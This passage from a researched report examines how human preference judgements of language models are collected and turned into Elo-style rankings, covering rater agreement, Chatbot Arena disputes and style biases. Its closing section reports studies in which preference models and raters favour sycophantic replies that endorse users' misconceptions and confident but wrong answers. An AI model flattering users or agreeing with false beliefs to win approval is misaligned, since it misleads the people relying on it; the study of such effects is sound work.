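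The instruction also limits what CAI's win over RLHF shows. The helpful-and-harmless RLHF model was trained on labels that probably favoured evasive replies, but the new raters marked such replies down. CAI was meant to produce the kind of reply they preferred. The result shows that CAI beat RLHF trained on the older labels. To show that AI labels are better than human ones, the study would have needed another RLHF model trained on human labels collected under the new instruction.

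With CAI, developers who change their minds about evasiveness can rewrite a few principles instead of collecting new labels, as RLHF requires. This makes CAI cheaper and faster to revise, but a harmlessness score is not evidence of either advantage.

### InstructGPT and raters from outside the training

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, on prompts that customers had typed into the company's web interface. The test prompts came from customers whose data had not been used in training. The raters were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI had screened for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harm. They had to work out what each customer wanted and skip prompts that were too unclear.

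Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and in 71 ± 4% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The choice of prompts could have biased these results. Customers had written them for early versions of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts written for GPT-3 and got similar results. The mix of tasks also matters. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks, 78% of the time. Such collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to mark automatically, like classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming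 made up about 57%. The preference for InstructGPT might well have been weaker on a set of prompts with more classification.

InstructGPT's raters also worked under different instructions in training and testing. Those who labelled the training data were told to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with other aims, while those in the final evaluation were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Raters in the final evaluation still preferred InstructGPT, so its result is harder to explain as a simple match between training labels and test instructions.

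*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers who trained it, because a good score may show only that the model has learned their quirks. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second set of raters who had supplied no training labels and had not taken the screening test. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers did.

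Ouyang and colleagues also divided their original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. That small drop suggests that most of what the models learned also applied to other raters. But all the raters came from the same two suppliers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how customers or the general public would choose.

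### How often raters agree

Studies usually check reliability by measuring how often raters agree. InstructGPT's held-out raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier application of RLHF, reports similar agreement among people choosing between summaries. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which evaluated openly available models, pairs of people judged 119 examples. The table compares these figures with those from Anthropic's RLHF study and from Safe RLHF, which trains on separate judgements of helpfulness and harm.

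| Study | Who agreed with whom | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues (RLHF) | Researchers with crowdworkers | Better reply in a chat | about 63% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with one another | Better summary | 72–73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with one another | Better reply | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Held-out raters with one another | Better reply | 77.3% |
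| Dai and colleagues (Safe RLHF) | Crowdworkers with one another | Helpfulness only | 69.00% |
| Dai and colleagues (Safe RLHF) | Crowdworkers with one another | Safety only | 66.53% |
| Dai and colleagues (Safe RLHF) | Crowdworkers with one another | One overall preference | 61.65% |
| *How Far Can Camels Go?* | Pairs of raters | Better reply, ties allowed | 72%, with half credit for some ties |

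These percentages do not show which raters are more skilled. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree on about half of all pairs, so 63% is not far above chance. The percentages also depend on how ties are counted. *How Far Can Camels Go?* awards half a point when one rater calls a tie and the other does not. Two raters who give the same answer on 60 of 100 pairs, opposite answers on 16 and differ over a tie on 24 would score 72% by this formula, but 60% if only identical answers counted.

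The difficulty of the comparison also has a large effect on agreement. In the summarization study, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters and the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. Agreement may also fall as models improve. In Anthropic's RLHF study, a preference model correctly predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between replies from the earliest models, but only 67% for replies from the latest.

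Some disagreement is plain error, which more raters can reduce. If each of two people independently picks the better reply with probability p, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If two people are equally accurate and make errors independently, an agreement rate of 72% implies that each is right about 83% of the time. The majority of three such people would be right about 92% of the time and would agree with a fourth such person on 78% of pairs. In the summarization study, taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the disagreements had come only from pairs of equally good summaries, a majority vote would not have helped.

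Errors of this kind also pull win rates towards 50%. If one model is better on 80% of prompts and each rater is right 83% of the time, it will win only about 70% of comparisons. Two careful studies of the same pair of models could report different win rates only because one had more accurate raters.

Figures from Safe RLHF suggest that agreement between raters also depends on the question they are asked. To compare their method with ordinary RLHF, Dai and colleagues changed only the question in the labelling task. Raters agreed less often on a single overall preference than on either helpfulness or harmlessness judged separately. When researchers inspected a tenth of the labels, they approved fewer than 80% of the overall preferences, compared with at least 90% of the separate judgements.

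In one of their examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One model gives a full answer, and another refuses and mentions the legal risks. Raters can agree that the first reply follows the request more fully and that the second is safer, but to pick a single winner they must each decide for themselves how much weight to give safety. Asking about the two qualities separately removes that decision from the raters, but the developer still has to make it when combining the two scores.

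### Age, country and expertise

Adding more raters of the same kind will not remove a difference in taste between groups. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, looked for such differences among 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once, over at least three turns. The researchers recruited separately by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and ranked 28 models within each group.

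Model rankings varied most with the age of the raters. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and did better with older raters.

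Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to separate. But the groups were roughly similar in size, so noise should have affected all three kinds of division about equally, and the larger effect of age is probably real. It may reflect different prompts as much as different tastes, since participants chose their own topics and older people may have asked about different things. The three researchers work at Prolific, which supplied the participants and has an interest in showing that careful recruitment matters.

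Their finding makes the ages of Anthropic's raters in 2022 relevant. Of the 28 regular crowdworkers who answered the survey in the RLHF study, 25 were under 45 and none was 55 or over.

Petrova and colleagues also asked about specific qualities, and participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. Everyday conversation seldom gives people a reason to prefer one model on safety, so an evaluator who wants a preference score for harmlessness needs prompts that test it, as Anthropic's red-teaming did.

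Country can matter as well. *PLURAL* (2026) tested a model adapted to the values of particular cultures against the unadapted version, without telling raters which was which. The analysis used the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + rater + question + country

where p is the probability of preferring the adapted model, β sets its overall level, and the other terms let individual raters, questions and countries differ. This prevents many answers from one person from counting as if they came from many people. The overall probability was 0.66. A second analysis put it at 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the difference from an even split was not significant. That does not establish that Brazilians differ from Indians, which would take a direct test of the difference between the two countries. The researchers had also hoped to include Malaysia and Zimbabwe but could not find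 enough participants there, a common limit on who gets to judge these models.

Evidence on expertise is weaker, because both of these recent studies varied who the raters were, not what they knew about the subject. In older work, Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to check facts, yet they often preferred replies with broken web links. People who miss a broken link are unlikely to catch a subtle error in medicine or law, so a general crowd's preference is poor evidence that an answer on such subjects is right.

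Replacing human raters with a language model also changes the result. In the Safe RLHF study, the final model gained 364 Elo points in helpfulness over the starting model when humans rated it, and 245 when GPT-4 did. Those gains correspond to predicted win rates of about 89% and 80%. The gains in harmlessness were closer, at 238 points from human raters and 268 from GPT-4.

### What an evaluator should record

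Some choices about how to collect preferences affect a score but aren't mentioned in its description. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares preferences for text and speech, excluded anyone who preferred a nonsensical reply to a coherent one. It also found that ratings varied with the order of the replies, their length, and how many items a person had already judged. Petrova and colleagues used a language model to detect lazy messages and removed participants after three warnings, which excluded less than 1.6% of them. Such filters are reasonable, but strict ones can change who remains in the sample.

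Raters can also change during a project. Anthropic's pool of crowdworkers changed during the RLHF study, and Bai and colleagues expected the pool's quality to have improved. They also found that Elo differences between some of their older models had narrowed since a previous test. They attributed this mostly to a change in how the models generated text, but thought it might also be partly because raters had got used to better models.

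The table lists what another team would need in order to repeat a preference test or explain why its own came out differently.

| Choice | What to record |
|---|---|
| Raters | Number of people, supplier, country, language, age, relevant expertise, and the share of judgements from the busiest few |
| Link to training | Whether the same people, or others from the same supplier, labelled the training data |
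| Selection and exclusion | Screening tests, attention checks, and how many people each one removed |
| Pay | Rate, and whether by the hour or by the task, since payment by the task rewards speed |
| Prompts | Who wrote them, for which model, the mix of subjects, and whether raters judged their own prompts or other people's |
| Conversation | Number of turns, and which reply the conversation continued from |
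| Question | Exact wording, including any rule on evasiveness, and whether helpfulness and harm had separate questions |
| Answers | Whether raters could declare a tie, what happened to ties and weak preferences, and how the replies were ordered |
| Agreement | Who agreed with whom, on how many items, and by which formula |
| Dates | When the judging took place, and any change of raters or instructions along the way |

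## Turning comparisons into win rates, Elo scores and rankings

The raters' results show which two models were compared on each prompt and which reply won. A win rate is enough to summarize the results for two models, but it can mislead when there are twenty, because a model compared mostly with weak opponents will have a higher win rate than an equally good one compared mostly with strong opponents. Evaluators therefore usually fit a statistical model that adjusts for the strength of the opponents. The standard choice is the one Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

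### The Bradley-Terry model and the Elo scale

The Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor a positive number, π, for its strength, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If A is twice as strong as B, it should win two comparisons out of three. Ratios of strength are awkward to read, so evaluators convert them to differences. On the Elo scale, 400 points stand for a tenfold ratio, so π = 10^(E/400). Putting this into the first equation and dividing top and bottom by π_A gives

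P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Preference models in RLHF use the same curve with different units, and a lead of one point there corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Rearranging the equation converts a win rate p into a lead:

E_A − E_B = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

| Elo lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 35 | 55.0% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

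A lead of 100 points therefore means that raters still prefer the lower-rated model more than a third of the time.

With many models, a computer searches for the set of scores that makes the observed results most probable. This lets the evaluator compare models that were never paired directly. If A beats B 60% of the time, A's odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C at the same rate, the Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds to get 2.25 to 1, and predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time.

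People often call the resulting scores "Elo", but the original Elo system works differently. It adjusts both players' ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far a single game can move a rating. Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, once used this system, and the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) warns that rankings can depend on settings such as K. Updating after every game suits chess players, who improve and decline. A language model normally stays the same, so there is no reason for its latest comparison to count more than its first. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024), by the operators of Chatbot Arena, explains that a single fit to all the results settles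 on a model's true strength, if one exists, but the running score never does. Chatbot Arena switched to a fit of this kind, the Bradley-Terry model, and kept the Elo scale.

### How uncertain a rating is

Suppose raters compare two models 400 times and prefer A in 220 comparisons. The win rate is 55%, and the formula gives

400 × log10(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 35 points

The standard error of the win rate, which measures how much it would vary by chance between repetitions of the test, is

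√(0.55 × 0.45 / 400) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 50.1% to 59.9%. Converted to Elo, that is roughly 1 to 70 points. The evaluator can be fairly confident that raters prefer A, but A's true lead could be anywhere from negligible to about twice the estimate.

Four times as many comparisons would halve the width of the interval, which would then run from about 18 to 52 points. An evaluator would need about 4,600 comparisons between the two models to distinguish a 10-point lead from no lead. These calculations assume that every comparison is independent. If raters make several choices in one conversation, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022, the true interval is wider.

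### Zero points, separate pools and ties

Only differences between scores have meaning. Adding 500 points to every model's score would leave every predicted win rate unchanged, so the publisher has to fix one score by convention. As Huang, Shen and colleagues explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Chatbot Arena fixed the open model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct at 1,114. A score of 1,300 therefore means that Chatbot Arena's voters rated a model 186 points above Mixtral.

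For the same reason, the difference between scores from separate pools of comparisons is not meaningful. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models and had several automated judges rate them. Under one reference judge, a writer trained with a fine-tuned judge peaked at 961 points, and a writer trained with an off-the-shelf judge peaked at 476. The difference of 485 points is meaningful because both ratings come from the same judge's comparisons. But each judge has its own fitted scale, so equal scores from two judges would not show that they agree.

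Including the same reference model in both pools lines up the zero points but doesn't make the scales equivalent. Rater errors shrink every lead. In the earlier example, they cut a win rate from 80% to about 70%, reducing an Elo lead from about 240 points to less than 150. Different prompts can change the lead too. So two developers who each report "100 points above the baseline" may have achieved quite different things.

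The treatment of ties also affects the size of a lead. Huang and colleagues describe how Chatbot Arena counted each decisive vote as two wins and each tie as one win plus one loss, so a tie gave each side the equivalent of half a win. Chatbot Arena has also suggested dropping ties. If a model wins 40 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 40, counting ties as half-wins gives it a 60% win rate and a lead of 70 Elo points. Dropping them gives it a 67% win rate and a lead of 120 points. The order of the two models is the same either way, but a developer who wants an impressive number has a reason to drop the ties.

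### What a single scale hides

Ranking models on a single scale requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more often. Preferences may not follow this pattern. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time and over equal numbers of comparisons. Each model wins half its comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Each prediction is off by ten percentage points, and collecting more data won't correct the error.

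Disagreement between groups disappears in the same way. If half the raters prefer A to B 80% of the time and the other half prefer B to A equally often, the overall win rate is 50% and the models tie. If the first group later supplies 70% of the votes, A's win rate rises to 62%, a lead of 85 Elo points, even though the models and the raters' preferences haven't changed. Petrova and colleagues found milder differences between age groups. Evaluators can detect such problems by publishing the win rate for each pair of models and fitting separate scores for each group.

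Which model wins can also depend on the prompt. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Across 2,000 comparisons, the mix shifted from mostly the first task to mostly the second. When the researchers withdrew D halfway through, the final ranking differed from the one with D present throughout, because D's results all came from the earlier mix. The win rates were invented, but the mix of prompts on Chatbot Arena has also shifted, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

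The fit also needs enough comparisons linking the models. If no model in one group has been compared with a model in another, the data contain no information about which group is better. The fit also fails if one group wins every comparison with the other, because the best-fitting gap between their scores is then infinite. Singh and colleagues simulated seven models with known strengths and found that a sparse set of pairings put the lower four in the wrong order, while a dense set recovered the true ranking.

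### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, LMArena, and is now called Arena. Visitors write their own prompts and can declare a tie. By May 2025 the site had collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 models, according to LMArena (2025). Investors follow its rankings, and developers cite them when they launch new models.

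Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several changes to the calculation. Since July 2025, the site has given less weight to comparisons between models that appear often, so that they don't dominate the Bradley-Terry fit. This widened the intervals and produced more ties. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons. It found that these voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation, so it added a term for each bias to the fit. The changelog doesn't give the size of either bias.

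Arena also publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which runs from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. If three models score 1,500, 1,495 and 1,480, each plus or minus 6, the first two both have a spread of 1 to 2, so Arena treats them as tied, and the third has a spread of 3 to 3.

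This rule is cautious. If the errors of two such scores are independent, a gap of about 8.5 points is significant at the 5% level, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 12. Two models that share a rank may therefore differ significantly, and a confidence interval for the difference between their scores would be a better test.

### The charges in The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 providers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. This method is approximate because models can misidentify themselves, but with it they found 27 unreleased variants from Meta, shortly before the company launched Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta variants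 were on the site's separate ranking for models that read images.

The operators answered in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The table sets the main charges beside their replies.

| Charge by Singh and colleagues | Reply by LMArena |
|---|---|
| An undisclosed policy let a few favoured providers test many variants privately. No academic lab tested any. | The policy has been public since 1 March 2024 and is open to all. Large labs submit more models because they develop more. Cohere, where several of the critics work, had nine models tested before release in 2025. |
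| Publishing only the best variant inflates scores, by about 100 points with 10 variants in one passage of the paper and about 50 points with 20 in another. | The gain is about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and it shrinks as new votes arrive. |
| Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. | The intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. |
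| Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. | Open models account for 40.9%. The best models appear more often to give visitors a better experience. |
| The site silently retired 205 of 243 public models. | The site will mark retired models explicitly. |
| Training on the site's data improved results by up to 112%. | That test used a fixed set of prompts and an automated judge, with no human votes. |

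Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Cohere's models compete in the ranking, and Arena earns money by selling evaluations to model developers. LMArena did not dispute the count of 27 in its list of factual objections.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately from "open-weight" ones, which anyone can download but whose training data or code may be secret. They report that open-weight models received 29.7% of the data and fully open-source models 8.9%. Together that is 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure of 40.9%. The two sides roughly agree on how much data open models received but disagree about whether that share is fair.

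The 112% figure comes from a training experiment. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures of data, with 0%, 30% and 70% taken from Chatbot Arena. They tested the results on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging each reply against one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. The last figure is 26.4 percentage points above the first, and

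(49.9 − 23.5) / 23.5 = 112%

LMArena is right that this doesn't show a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena itself. The 112% is also a relative increase, which sounds more dramatic than a rise from winning about a quarter of comparisons to winning about half. Singh and colleagues defend the test by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena's human rankings. But that correlation is across ordinary models, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained on the site's prompts would gain as much with human voters.

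The experiment still supports their more general point that the site's data help a model with the kind of prompts the site receives. The model did not simply improve at everything, since its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Having more of the site's recent prompts can also help a provider prepare for future ones, whether or not any provider has done this deliberately. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025.

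### What choosing the best of 27 variants is worth

The dispute over private testing depends largely on a statistical effect that appears even if all the variants are equally good. Each variant's measured score is its true level plus some random error. A provider that publishes only the highest score will tend to pick a variant whose error happened to be positive. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error σ, the expected highest score is

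true level + m × σ

where m depends on the number of variants. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of 27 equally good variants should therefore score about two standard errors above its true level. A single honest test would have only about a 2% chance of doing so well.

The number of Elo points the best-scoring variant gains by luck depends on how many votes each variant gets. Near an even win rate, one percentage point equals about 7 Elo points. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 Elo points, so the best of 27 variants gains about 13 points by luck. With 1,000 votes each, it gains about 22. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, the same calculation gives about 14 points, not far from LMArena's figure of 11. Ties reduce the random error, which could explain the difference.

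Luck alone therefore can't produce the 100 points that Singh and colleagues mention, at least with thousands of votes per variant. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, argues that the simulation behind that number mixes random error with real differences between variants. The simulation's result depends almost entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. The operators don't object to selecting on real differences, because they think benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model.

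A calculation can separate the two. Suppose that the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points and that measurement adds an error of 6 points. The top scorer should then measure about

2.0 × √(10² + 6²) ≈ 23 points

above the average variant. Its share of luck is 6² / (10² + 6²), or 26%. About 17 of the 23 points are therefore a real advantage with the site's voters, and 6 are luck.

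Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, on the live site, and their scores differed by 17 points. As LMArena says, a gap of that size is unremarkable when each score has a standard error of about 11 points. But a provider can exploit this noise by entering many variants. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference as well as luck.

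The operators' defence is more convincing for a single model's score than for comparisons between companies. If one company publishes the best of 27 variants and another submits only one, the first company's score includes some luck and the benefit of tuning to these voters. Singh and colleagues simulated a weaker family of models overtaking a stronger one in this way. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison also thought the operators had avoided the issue. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025), he asked for a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants tested and the scores of those never released.

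New votes after release reduce the part of the winning variant's score due to luck, because the variant is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. If the site pools old and new votes, that part shrinks gradually. With 3,000 votes from before release and 3,000 from after, about half of it remains. An unbiased score would use only the votes cast after the provider chose the variant.

Developers face the same problem in their own tests. If all 24 snapshots in the Constitutional AI study had been equally harmless, with about 678 comparisons each, we would still expect the highest-scoring one to land about 26 points above its true level by chance. A developer who reports only the best snapshot should test it again with new comparisons.

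### Llama 4 and the current rules

In April 2025, Meta launched Llama 4 and advertised its high position on Chatbot Arena, where one version had reached second place. Meta released a different version. Willison reproduces a statement from Chatbot Arena's operators, which describes the ranked model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, as customised to optimise for human preference. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the released version to the site and promised to revise their rules.

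People who downloaded Llama 4 got a different model from the experimental one that voters had judged, so they could learn little about it from the score. This was a bigger problem than random error, since the experimental model may have pleased voters as much as its score suggested. The mismatch matters even more for a claim about alignment than for one about popularity, because a change in training that makes replies more appealing could also change what a model refuses.

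The operators have revised their rules several times since then. In May 2025 they introduced a "provisional" label for models whose provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The label stayed until the model had 2,000 new votes. In September 2025 they replaced this with a "preliminary" label for any model tested anonymously before its release.

The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keep that label until the model has "enough" new votes, but don't give a number. Providers may still test several anonymous variants, subject to the site's capacity. Arena gives them the results privately, usually after at least 1,000 votes, and then removes the variants. The rules don't cap the number of variants or require every score to be published. Singh and colleagues had asked for both changes, suggesting a limit of three variants at a time. In late 2026,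 a reader still can't tell from a model's score how many other variants its developer tested.

The rules do deal with the Llama 4 problem more directly. A provider can have a model ranked up to two weeks before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it has tested the public version. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the provider can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, which addresses the complaint about silent removals.

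### When two votes decide first place

Even with honest entries, first place can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues searched 57,477 votes released by Chatbot Arena for the smallest number whose removal would change the leader. Removing two, or 0.003% of the total, was enough. The two models that changed places were both preview versions of GPT-4.

Checking every possible set of votes would take too long, so the method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models and removes the most influential ones. It then refits the scores to confirm that the order has changed. Any change it finds is certain because of this check, but it can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order.

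In both decisive votes, the voter preferred a much weaker model to a version of GPT-4. One prompt asked how to make Python code installable, and the other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to review the replies, and it predicted that a typical user would have chosen the GPT-4 reply in both cases. Such upsets have an unusually strong effect because the Bradley-Terry model gives them a low probability.

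The result mostly shows how close the two leaders were. If a model has won half of 5,000 comparisons, deleting one loss raises its win rate by 0.01 percentage points, or about 0.07 Elo points. Deleting an upset might change the score by up to twice as much. Removing two votes can therefore change the order only if the gap is a small fraction of an Elo point. The standard error with 5,000 votes is about 5 points, so anyone who had checked the intervals would already have considered the two models tied.

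Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the second-placed model from the data. Changing the leader then required dropping 38 votes. With the second- to fifth-placed models all removed, it required dropping 63, still only 0.1% of the votes. However, these were the most damaging votes they could find. When they dropped 1% of the votes at random instead, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. In a Bradley-Terry ranking of NBA basketball teams, dropping 17 of 109,892 games was also enough to change the top team.

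Ranking models by whether their intervals overlap reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Huang and colleagues ranked models this way, they had to remove 29 votes to change which models shared first place. Any rule with a cut-off has this weakness, because a model may fall very close to the cut-off. The finding is a good reason to distrust a claim that depends on a model being first, but it casts little doubt on a lead of 100 points.

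When the leading models are this close, two reasonable ways of filtering the votes could easily put different models first. According to Arena's changelog, a filter for repeated prompts removes around 10% of votes, and another removes votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. These filters are sensible, but they discard thousands of times more votes than the two that separated the GPT-4 versions.

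Better questions might separate the top models more clearly. On MT-Bench, with human experts as judges, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%) to change which model ranked first. They suggest that expert raters and carefully written questions explain this stability. But the data covered only six models, which probably had wider gaps between them. The ranking was also fairly stable when a language model judged the answers, so expert raters can't be the whole explanation.

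Arena has tried something similar with its Expert ranking, which began in November 2025 and uses only the hardest 5.5% of prompts. Arena reports that these prompts separate models more sharply. However, using 5.5% of the votes makes the standard errors about four times as large, so the order at the top becomes more certain only if the leads grow by a larger factor than that.

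## Checking whether preferences track quality

A large, statistically significant lead shows that raters prefer one model's answers, but not that those answers are more accurate or useful. A rater can see at a glance that an answer is long, tidy, confident or agreeable, but may need ten minutes to find out that it is wrong. A model can therefore win more comparisons by improving only the qualities that are easy to see, without giving better answers.

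Evaluators can estimate this effect by adding a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = (θ_A − θ_B) + γ(z_A − z_B)

Here p is the probability that a rater prefers A's answer, θ is a model's strength, z is a feature of the answer such as its length, and γ measures how strongly that feature sways raters. If the two models are equally strong and A's answers are one unit longer, a γ of 0.25 gives A a win rate of 56%. An evaluator who left out the style term would credit A with a lead of 43 Elo points.

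### Length and formatting

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, fitted this model to votes from a site where researchers compare answers to questions about scientific literature. The coefficient for length was 0.141. They cite larger values for three sites used by a more general public: 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, 0.27 for Vision Arena, where prompts include images, and 0.33 for Search Arena, where models search the web. If all four sites measured length in the same units, one extra unit would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to between 53.5% and 58%.

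These coefficients come from ordinary votes, so they mix any bias towards long answers with the value of the extra content. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers score 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, from 1 to 5. Scores rose with length until the texts became repetitive. If length alone had raised scores, they should have kept rising, so the crowdworkers were probably responding at least partly to content.

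The effect of formatting is harder to measure on SciArena because the site tells models to write plain text and uses a second model to strip out any remaining bold type or bullet points. But the answers keep their citations, which can also make a text look well researched. On Search Arena, voters favoured answers with more citations (γ = 0.209), and they favoured irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.27) as ones that supported the text (0.29). On SciArena, the number of citations hardly mattered (0.039), supporting citations helped an answer (0.155), and irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt it (−0.154). Search Arena's voters apparently rewarded answers for looking well sourced, while SciArena's voters checked at least some of the sources.

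### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone by giving five models hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, simply or in complex language. They also collected answers without these instructions. One group of crowdworkers, who were allowed to look up facts online, marked errors in the answers. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

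| Instruction on tone | Crowdworkers found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two columns rank the styles in opposite orders, with assertive answers the most accurate by the crowdworkers' count and the least accurate by the researchers'. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so the differences between styles in their column could be due to chance. The gap between the columns grows from about 5 points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones. That increase is roughly twice its standard error, so it is probably real. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

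Overall scores from a separate group of crowdworkers had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. This correlation alone can't establish that tone raised the scores, because better answers may also sound more certain. But in an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered overall scores far less than refusals did. A model could therefore raise its scores somewhat by sounding certain, with only a small penalty for being wrong.

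### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic model seeks approval in unwanted ways, usually by agreeing with or flattering the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for the origin of this behaviour in the helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's RLHF study. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used these features to predict which reply the crowdworker had chosen. No single feature changed the probability that a reply was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

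In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The preference model used to train Claude 2 chose a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception over a brief correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates how much the model favors agreement, because the brief correction gave no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually chose it, though it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The sycophantic replies were also unusually strong, since each was the one that another preference model rated highest out of 4,096 attempts.

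When crowdworkers compared the explained corrections with the sycophantic replies, they also tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They had no internet access and, unlike the imagined user, did not hold the mistaken belief. Someone who does hold it might prefer the sycophantic reply more often.

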